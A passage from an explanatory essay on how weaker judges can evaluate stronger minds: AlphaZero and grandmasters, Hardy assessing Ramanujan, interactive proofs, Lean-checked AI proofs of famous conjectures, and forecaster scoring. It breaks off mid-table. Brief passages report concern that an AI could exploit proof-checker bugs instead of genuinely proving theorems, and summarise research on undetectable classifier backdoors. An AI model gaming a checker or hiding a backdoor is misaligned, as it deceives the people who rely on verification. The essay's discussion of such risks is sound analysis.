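The study was small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the players may have learned more than their scores show, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles and then chose another.

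A grandmaster did not learn one concept, which involved using extra space on the board to build up an attack instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, though not all the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may take more examples to learn.

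The grandmasters' comments are good evidence that experts can later understand some reasoning they could not find themselves. How much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn is unknown, because Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that seemed teachable. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and a novice rated 800 would probably have needed years of chess lessons to understand the explanation about the bishop.

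## Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

A chess spectator who understands none of the moves can still see who won, but mathematics has no opponent or final score. Someone who receives a strange theorem without a proof has to prove it, find somebody who can, or judge it by the other theorems that came with it. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy did some of each in 1913, after receiving a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras.

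Hardy printed much of the letter in an obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*. Ramanujan wrote that he earned £20 a year in the accounts department of the Port Trust and had no university education. He said he had found an expression that gave the number of primes below any given number with negligible error. He asked Hardy to look through the enclosed papers and help him publish anything of value. In this letter and later ones, he stated about 120 theorems, almost all without proof.

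### Earlier readers

A professor of engineering in Madras had already sent some of Ramanujan's results to M. J. M. Hill, a mathematician at University College London. Hill (1912) replied that he could not read Ramanujan's paper during term, but that Ramanujan had clearly fallen into the "pitfalls" of divergent series, which are sums that do not settle down to a finite value. His evidence was three results, including

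1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12.

Hill pointed out that all three sums are infinite, and recommended a textbook. He was right in the ordinary sense of "sum", but Ramanujan was using another. As Rao explains in *Life and work of the Mathemagician Srinivasa Ramanujan*, −1/12 is a value of the Riemann zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend it in a standard way to other values of s. The extended function equals −1/12 at s = −1, where the series would be 1 + 2 + 3 + …

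Ramanujan repeated this sum in his second letter to Hardy and predicted that Hardy would direct him to the lunatic asylum. He asked Hardy to verify his results by ordinary methods and, if they agreed, to grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". He was asking for indirect assessment, because Hardy would have to judge a method he had not seen by results he could check.

Some people in Madras thought highly of Ramanujan although they couldn't follow his mathematics. Narayana Iyer, a manager at the Port Trust and a fairly good mathematician, told him to add at least ten steps between every two of his own. A district official, Ramachandra Rao, agreed to pay Ramanujan's living expenses only after several meetings, a professor's letter vouching for the work, and a step-by-step explanation from Ramanujan.

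### How Hardy sorted the formulas

Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood went through the formulas together one evening. By the account of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences, they started at about nine and had decided before midnight that the writer was a genius and not a fraud. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, a book of lectures, reconstructs his reaction to 15 of the theorems:

| Theorems | Subject | What Hardy made of them |
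|---|---|---|
| 3 | Integrals and a continued fraction | One was classical, one was in a 1907 paper, and one resembled results of his own |
| 2 | Integrals | He proved them, with more trouble than he expected |
| 4 | Infinite series | One was well known, and the others were much harder than they looked |
| 1 | Elliptic functions | An expert could see which theory it came from |
| 3 | Continued fractions | They "defeated me completely" |
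| 2 | Approximate formulas in number theory | One was false and the other misleading |

Hardy first gave this account in 1936, by which time other mathematicians had proved the 13 correct theorems, and he admitted that he could not be impartial about Ramanujan. His reply to Ramanujan's letter was more cautious. MacTutor's *8th February* quotes the reply, in which he divided the results into those already known or easy to deduce, those that were new but more curious than important, and those that seemed new and important. He said he needed to see some proofs before he could judge the work properly.

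One of the three formulas that defeated him was

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2] · e^(2π/5).

The left side is a continued fraction, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. If every power of e were replaced by 1, it would be easy to evaluate, because its denominator would be 1 plus a copy of the whole fraction. Its value x would satisfy x = 1/(1 + x), which gives about 0.618. This method fails for Ramanujan's fraction because the power of e is different at every level. He still gave its exact value, using only square roots and a single power of e.

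Anyone with a calculator can test the formula without knowing why it is true. Since e^(−2π) is about 0.00187 and the later terms are far smaller, the left side is about 0.998136. The right side is about 0.284079 × 3.513586, which is also about 0.998136. Six matching decimals do not prove the formula, and a patient crank could find a combination of roots that matches that closely, so a serious test would need many more.

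### From checked results to unchecked ones

Hardy concluded that these three formulas must be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". Taken literally, this argument is weak, because Ramanujan had invented a false formula in the same letter. A stronger version relies on the theorems Hardy could check. They showed that Ramanujan was a very good mathematician, so his other theorems were likely to be true.

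Bayes' rule shows how strong this inference can be. Hardy did no such calculation, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a great mathematician's results are right with probability 0.95 and a crank's with probability 0.1, and that Hardy checks ten results and finds them all right. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this is with each kind of author, is

(0.95 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 9.5¹⁰ ≈ 6 billion.

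Suppose also that Hardy initially thought the writer was a thousand times more likely to be a crank than a great mathematician. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 6 billion gives odds of about six million to one that the writer is a great mathematician.

Successful checks also make the unchecked results more credible. Before checking anything, Hardy should have given each formula a probability of about 0.10 of being true, because the author seemed almost certain to be a crank. After ten formulas proved correct, he should have raised the probability for each remaining formula to about 0.95. This evidence could not raise it further, because even a great mathematician is sometimes wrong. Among 120 theorems, he should have expected about six to be false.

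The calculation treats the ten results as independent, but several correct formulas could come from a single discovery. Ramanujan told Hardy that one of his continued fractions was a special case of a theorem, which was a special case of a more general one. If the ten results counted as only three independent ones, the ratio would be 9.5³, or about 857, and a crank would still be slightly more likely.

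The same rule can explain how Hill went wrong. He marked three results as errors. A great mathematician would make an error with probability 0.05 and a crank with probability 0.9, so each error divides the odds that Ramanujan was a great mathematician by 18, and three divide them by 5,832. Hill's low opinion of the work was reasonable given his marking, but he had marked the results by a definition Ramanujan was not using, much as Dunning's students marked a perfect paper against their own wrong answers. He should also have counted the three sums as roughly one piece of evidence, since they all depended on the same unusual idea.

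### Whether Ramanujan had copied them

Hardy needed evidence other than ten correct results to rule out copying. Someone who copied theorems from a good book would be right about 95% of the time, as would a great mathematician, so the likelihood ratio between the two would be 1 however many results Hardy checked.

Hardy's answer in the lectures was that "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". The unfamiliar formulas support this claim about prior odds. Hardy had never seen anything like the three continued fractions, so a thief would have needed access to another great mathematician's unpublished work.

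Ramanujan could easily have copied the theorems that Hardy already knew, and Hardy could not check the ones that defeated him, though these would have been hard to copy. The best evidence that Ramanujan was neither a crank nor a copyist was therefore the results that Hardy did not recognise but could prove. These included two integrals that he proved with some trouble, although he found the integrals the least impressive part of the letter.

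Hardy later found further evidence in Ramanujan's mistakes. One of Ramanujan's formulas for counting primes was equivalent to one that Bernhard Riemann had found, and the Madras library had a book, George Mathews's *Theory of Numbers*, with a chapter that reproduced Riemann's work. But the chapter also explained that the primes depend on the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero, and Ramanujan's theory took no account of these. Hardy thought it incredible that Ramanujan, who was well able to follow the chapter, could have read it and then built a theory that ignored its main point.

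This argument does not show that everything in the letters was Ramanujan's own. Hardy believed that Ramanujan had learned about elliptic functions from some book, and estimated that about two-thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India was rediscovery. Hardy saw him almost every day for several years but hardly ever asked him where a result came from, and later regretted it.

### The false claims about primes

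Ramanujan claimed that his method would give the number of primes up to 100 million, generally with no error and sometimes with an error of 1 or 2. His examples went no higher than 1,000, where his formula was wrong by at most 0.2. Hardy's table shows that the formula gives 88 too many at ten million, where the true number is 664,579, and 97 too many at 100 million, where the true number is 5,761,455. The formula is still remarkably accurate there, to about one part in 60,000, but the claim was false. Ramanujan also believed that the error would stay small however far one counted, but it eventually exceeds any limit.

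A patient layman could have refuted the claim about 100 million by working out the formula and comparing the result with published counts of primes. More general claims about primes are harder to test this way. Carl Friedrich Gauss and others thought another formula, the logarithmic integral, always gives too many primes once the numbers are large. It did so wherever anyone had data, which by Hardy's time went up to a billion, but Littlewood proved that it also gives too few infinitely often.

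Hardy's obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* quotes another false claim of Ramanujan's, about primes that are one less than a multiple of 4, such as 7, and primes that are one more, such as 13. Ramanujan said that, as one counts upward, the first kind would outnumber the second by an ever larger margin.

Ramanujan's mistakes were mostly in one part of number theory, so a single success rate of 0.95 for all his results is too simple. Ten correct series and integrals are good evidence for an eleventh, but much weaker evidence for a claim about primes, where he lacked the necessary theory. Hardy was right to think Ramanujan a great mathematician, but that didn't justify believing all his claims. Ramanujan's confidence was no guide to which claims were correct, since Hardy reports that Ramanujan attached the greatest importance to his results on primes.

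Hardy also made a mistake in correcting him. Ramanujan had given an integral for counting the numbers that are squares or sums of two squares, such as 4, 5 and 8. Hardy said that it was no better than a simpler formula that Edmund Landau had published in 1908. But Ciolan, Languasco and Moree (2021), in *Landau and Ramanujan approximations for divisor sums and coefficients of cusp forms*, report that he was relying on a flawed paper by one of his students. For large x, the true count is close to

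(Kx / √(log x)) · (1 + c / log x),

where K is about 0.764 and log is the natural logarithm. The mathematician Daniel Shanks calculated that c is about 0.582, according to *On some claims in Ramanujan's 'unpublished' manuscript*. Ramanujan's integral amounts to taking c = 0.5, and Landau's formula to taking c = 0. Ramanujan's version is therefore more accurate for large numbers, though less accurate than he claimed.

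### How close the judge has to be

Hardy did not have to be Ramanujan's equal at continued fractions to judge his letter. With the invented numbers above, four independent successes would make Ramanujan about eight times as likely to be a great mathematician as a crank. A judge who can check only 4 of 120 theorems might therefore learn a good deal about the other 116.

However, a weak judge can probably check only the easy theorems. A schoolteacher who could verify only the simplest algebra in a letter might rule out a crank. But a competent mathematician would get the same algebra right, so the teacher could not tell competence from greatness, which is another example of saturation. Hardy could prove results that were hard even for him, and he knew his field well enough to see that others were harder still. Proofs that a person or a computer can check line by line would make the judge's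 task easier, but Ramanujan had sent almost none.

Hardy was also stronger than Ramanujan in some respects. He thought Ramanujan was better than any other mathematician in the world in his own areas of mathematics. But Ramanujan had never heard of Cauchy's theorem, a basic result about functions of complex numbers, and had only a vague idea of what a proof was. Hardy could find Ramanujan's errors about primes because he knew things that Ramanujan did not. A judge facing a mind that was stronger in every field would not have this advantage.

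Most people could not check the harder theorems and had to rely on mathematicians. Sir Francis Spring, the chairman of the Port Trust, showed Ramanujan's work to Gilbert Walker, a meteorologist who had once lectured in mathematics at Cambridge. Walker recognised its quality, although it had little in common with his own work, and named Hardy as the most competent judge of its value. On Walker's recommendation, the University of Madras gave Ramanujan a scholarship of 75 rupees a month. Walker knew that Hardy was already corresponding with Ramanujan, so the university could not treat the two men's opinions as fully independent.

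## Checking proofs that the checker could not have found

Hardy asked Ramanujan for proofs because a reader can often check a proof that they could never have found. A written proof divides a long argument into small steps, and checking a step usually takes much less ability than thinking of it. Mathematicians came to depend heavily on this difference in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved several famous conjectures by arguments that nobody yet understood.

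### Colouring a map

Suppose someone has to colour a map of 50 countries in three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour. There are 3⁵⁰ ways to assign the colours, about 7 × 10²³. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 23 million years to try them all. Cleverer methods are much faster, but on the hardest large maps every known method is slow.

A child could check a finished colouring of a map of 50 countries in a few minutes by making sure that no two neighbours share a colour. If each country is in one piece, there are at most 144 pairs of neighbours to check. The child would then know that a valid colouring exists, whoever or whatever found it.

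Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in P if a computer can answer it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, such as a finished colouring, that a computer can check within the same kind of time limit. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, in which case every answer that is quick to check would also be quick to find.

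Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the question the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about. Three days after that post, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers had seen VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

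P versus NP also affects what a proof reveals about its author. The problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof within a given length is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that, with a fast enough method for solving this problem, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. If such a method existed, a correct proof would be poor evidence that its author was brilliant, because the author might have just run the method.

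A finished colouring can prove only that a map has a valid colouring. If a map has none, no known kind of short certificate would always prove it, and a hundred failed attempts to colour the map do not prove it either. A stronger mind could know that no valid colouring exists and still have no short proof to give the checker.

### Questioning a prover who may lie

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed getting round this by letting the weaker party ask questions. An interactive proof has a verifier, who can do only quick calculations but can toss coins, and a prover, who has unlimited computing power and may lie.

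A popular illustration uses a colour-blind man with two balls that look the same to him. His friend tells him that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks his friend whether they were swapped. If there were no visible difference, the friend could only guess. After enough correct answers, the man knows that his friend can see a difference he can't, although he still doesn't know what red looks like.

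Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same idea for graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because two graphs with 100 points have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible renamings, and every one of them has to fail. The protocol avoids going through them:

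1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose graph A or graph B.
2. The verifier scrambles a copy of the chosen graph by renaming its points at random, and sends the copy to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the copy came from A or B.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin, then starts again with a new toss and a new scrambling.

If graphs A and B are not isomorphic, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of A looks exactly like a scrambled copy of B, so even that prover can only guess, and it is right half the time. The probability that it guesses correctly twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

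The coin flip must stay secret, because a prover who could see it would always answer correctly. The verifier must also scramble the graph properly, but doesn't need to understand how the prover recognised it.

### How far questioning can go

Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover exactly the class PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using memory limited by a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more. One PSPACE question is whether White can force a win within a limited number of moves in chess on a board of any size. A sufficiently powerful prover could convince a chess novice with an ordinary computer that White has such a win.

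The method turns the question into a sum with an enormous number of terms, then tests the prover's total at random points. A tiny sum shows how it catches a liar. Let

g(x, y) = 3x + y + xy,

and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, but the prover claims it is 10.

1. The verifier asks for the formula that results from adding over y only. The true one is 7x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. The liar needs them to add up to 10, so it sends a false formula, such as 8x + 1.
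2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 41 and the true one gives 36. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the liar is very unlikely to have got away with it at this point.
3. The liar now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41. The true formula for g(5, y) is 6y + 15, so it has to send another false one, such as 11y + 15.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 4, and works out g(5, 4) without help. The answer is 39, but the liar's formula gives 59.

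With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds like these and one calculation at the end. The verifier can even announce each random number, as long as the prover has already sent the formula that the verifier will use it to test.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also asked how much a verifier has to learn to be convinced. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found one for colouring a map with three colours. The prover randomly swaps the colours, so that all the red countries might become blue, and covers the whole map. The verifier chooses two neighbouring countries, and the prover uncovers only those two. They then start again with a new random swap.

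If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one of the 144 pairs must fail, so the verifier has at least a 1 in 144 chance of catching the prover each round. After 2,000 rounds, a cheating prover has less than a one in a million chance of escaping detection. An honest prover shows only random pairs of different colours, which the verifier could have made up itself. The verifier therefore becomes almost certain that a valid colouring exists without learning anything that would help it colour the map.

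These results show that a judge can be far weaker than a prover it doesn't trust and still avoid being fooled, but only under certain conditions:

- The question must be precise enough to have a definite answer.
- The prover must not know the verifier's random choices before answering.
- Someone must have proved a limit on how often a lying prover could pass.

Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine, lacks the last of these. The prover must also be willing to answer, and it proves a claim about graphs or games, which may be a small part of what a judge wants to know about the prover's intelligence.

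### What Lean checks and what people must read

Mathematicians mostly publish written proofs that omit steps the author expects readers to fill in, so mistakes in those steps can go unnoticed. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and has so many steps that a computer generally checks it. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a program that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

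Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days.

The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, the rules allow a step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". Checking a step doesn't require knowing why it is useful, so the kernel can check proofs that are far beyond its ability to find.

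But the kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people began to worry that an AI would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI almost certainly could exploit one. However, he observed on 20 November that nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

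The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false proof. This guarantee is much like the one against a lying prover in an interactive proof, although it assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

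A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a statement but will not accept any proof of it.

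A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition and the "theorem" would be trivially true. People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses, though they can skip the proof.

For some theorems, even understanding the statement takes a lot of reading. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Understanding the statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This is reasonable, since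 most random errors in the definitions would have made the statement false and so impossible to prove. But the proof would not rule out an error that made the theorem easier.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a careless rush would more likely do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it.

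A reader can also overlook what the Lean code leaves out. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture by Christer Lech that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily assume that Lean had checked everything.

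### Unique games and matrix multiplication

One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In these games, a verifier asks each of two provers a question. The provers cannot talk to each other, and for every answer from one, exactly one answer from the other is acceptable. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games that the provers can almost always win from games that they can hardly ever win. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP. It follows from the conjecture that for many practical problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods give.

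Lean checked the proof before people understood it. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that there was a Lean certificate, but that people apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help. To find out what one central component achieved, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which combined claims from all over the paper. She found "a completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the proof and called it "alien craziness", but she also thought people had a lot to learn from it.

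Moshkovitz knew the codes that earlier researchers had used, so she could judge that the proof was original before she could follow it. A novice with the same Lean certificate would know only that the theorem was true. Human experts were not far behind the AI in at least some respects, since three computer scientists had just rushed out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

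The same release contained a faster way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had reduced this to about n^2.37. OpenAI's method needs about n^(9/4), or n^2.25. People understood this result quickly. Three weeks after the release, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published his own account of the proof, with an explicit algorithm, in Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*.

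On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so 9/4 is exact. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says that OpenAI's paper is 111 pages long and that Lean has checked part of it, including the exponent.

The result also gives a case where checking provably takes fewer operations than finding. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test of whether an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² operations, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, so twenty tests reduce the risk to about one in a million. Since multiplying needs about n^(9/4) operations, the checker's advantage grows like n^(1/4). For matrices with 10,000 rows that is a factor of about 10, ignoring constants, which is much smaller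 than the advantage in map colouring.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis is that, apart from some simple exceptions, all the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero have a real part of 1/2. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading that many pages would take almost 14 years at 50 pages a day.

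Checking the Lean code took about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop and use Lean certified the proof after answering four questions from Buzzard's post:

1. Is the statement right? Alpöge had used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
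2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? The checkers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it.

The exported proof was 61.6 gigabytes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). One checker took 27 minutes 42 seconds to check it, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds.

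A human proof that appeared on the same day shows how much the format matters. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was 940 pages long and had no Lean version. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft was less than 1% as long as the written versions of Alpöge's proof and far easier to read, but people had much less reason to believe it.

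The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true. How much it shows about Claude's intelligence depends on how much of the work Alpöge did. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore clearer evidence of what an AI system can do alone. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

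Famous open problems also avoid saturation, since no mathematician had proved this hypothesis in the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

### Accepting a theorem without understanding it

People who accept a correct answer from someone in their group have often followed the explanation too. With the AI proofs of 2026, mathematicians had to decide how much value there was in accepting a proof without following its explanation.

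Accepting a theorem means treating it as true and being ready to use it, and this can be valuable in itself. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward, the logarithmic integral differs from the true number of primes up to x by less than

√x · log x / (8π).

For x = 100 million, Schoenfeld's limit is about 7,300, and the actual difference is 754. Mathematicians can now use the limit without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, even if they never read Alpöge's code.

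Understanding a theorem takes more than checking its proof. It includes being able to explain why the theorem is true and use its ideas elsewhere. A computer check doesn't help with this, so people can have a checked proof without realising what it shows. OpenAI's paper on the 9/4 exponent also contained the first lower bound of its kind for deciding whether all the items in a list are different, a problem open since the 1970s. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI noticed this result until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

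Many mathematicians think that understanding is the purpose of their work. In June 2026 the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the problems AI is causing in mathematical research. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, supported it on the grounds that the goal of such research is "human understanding of mathematics" (quoted in Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

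In September, 25 Fields medallists made the point more sharply in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians previously had little reason to separate solving from understanding, because people who solved a hard problem nearly always understood something new and could teach it to others.

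Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of mathematical understanding change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is fair as a forecast, but different people understood different parts of the classification when mathematicians accepted it, whereas much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have had no human reader when the Lean community certified it.

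The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) denies that anyone could responsibly claim to understand the proof, or that any mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The first objection is strong, but the second sets a standard that ordinary mathematics does not meet either, since journals publish long proofs after a few people have read them. The association also issued the statement a few hours before the Lean community announced its checks.

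Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. But some already rely on Lean to decide whether to accept a proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September Tristan Buckmaster published three new results on the equations of fluid flow but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

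### Research proposals and other work without a checker

A kernel can check proofs because mathematicians agree on the rules of proof, but most work, including judging research proposals, has no such rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a judge can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best AI model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

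The human figure shows that even people with relevant knowledge often disagree. It does not show how often they are right, because the labels are also opinions. Suppose the labeller and the judge are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives p ≈ 0.87. But if both judges prefer fashionable ideas, they could agree 77% of the time and be right much less often. A superintelligence whose proposals were excellent but unfashionable might score badly with them.

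Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is generally easier than generation. His examples include NP problems, sports, consumer products and academic research. Spectators can see who won a match they could not have played in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. He admits that evaluating research is hard, but thinks it is still easier than doing research. *TASTE* measures how well judges choose between proposals, but not how hard it would be for them to write good ones, so it does not settle whether evaluation is easier.

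John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) rejects the claim that checking is generally easier than generating. For example, anyone can learn to write a program that prints a word and stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Checking is harder in this case because the checker must handle any program it is given, whereas the writer can choose an easy one.

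Wentworth has also used the example of portable air conditioners. A one-hose model blows hot air out of the house, which draws warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere. Buyers can check only the part of the result they know to look for, so Goldman's owner, who feels the room getting cooler, can tell that the machine works but may never realise that a two-hose model would work better.

Checking becomes harder still when the producer wants to deceive. Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that lets someone with a secret key change its output by slightly altering an input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the classifier's answers would reveal the backdoor, and for some kinds of classifier even a full inspection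 would not.

The best reply on Leike's side is to make the producer supply something that is easy to check. A program can come with a formal proof that it always stops. Turing's theorem is then no obstacle, because the checker has to deal only with programs that come with such a proof. A superintelligence might find these proofs easily. But this method requires someone to state precisely what the product should do, and nobody knows how to write that statement for a good research proposal. People could instead carry out both proposals in a pair and see which one leads to something useful, but that might take years, and even a good proposal can fail through bad luck.

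## Forecasters judged by their record

When a claim is about the future, the judge can sometimes wait to see whether it comes true. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an astronomer could work out whether it would happen, but ordinary people could only guess. On the day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens.

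Even a novice with no opinions in the field can test an expert by recording what the expert predicted and later checking what happened. Novices can check this record themselves, whereas relying on credentials means trusting someone else's judgement. This is one reason to agree with Goldman that track records may be a novice's best evidence.

Eclipse predictions are easy to score because astronomers give definite answers. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning isn't simply wrong if the candidate loses, so judging such forecasts requires a scoring rule.

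### Scoring a probability

The best-known rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is

score = (q − x)²,

where q is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good. A perfect forecast gets 0, a completely wrong one gets 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Here are two invented forecasters on five questions:

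| Question | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Bruno's forecast | Bruno's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
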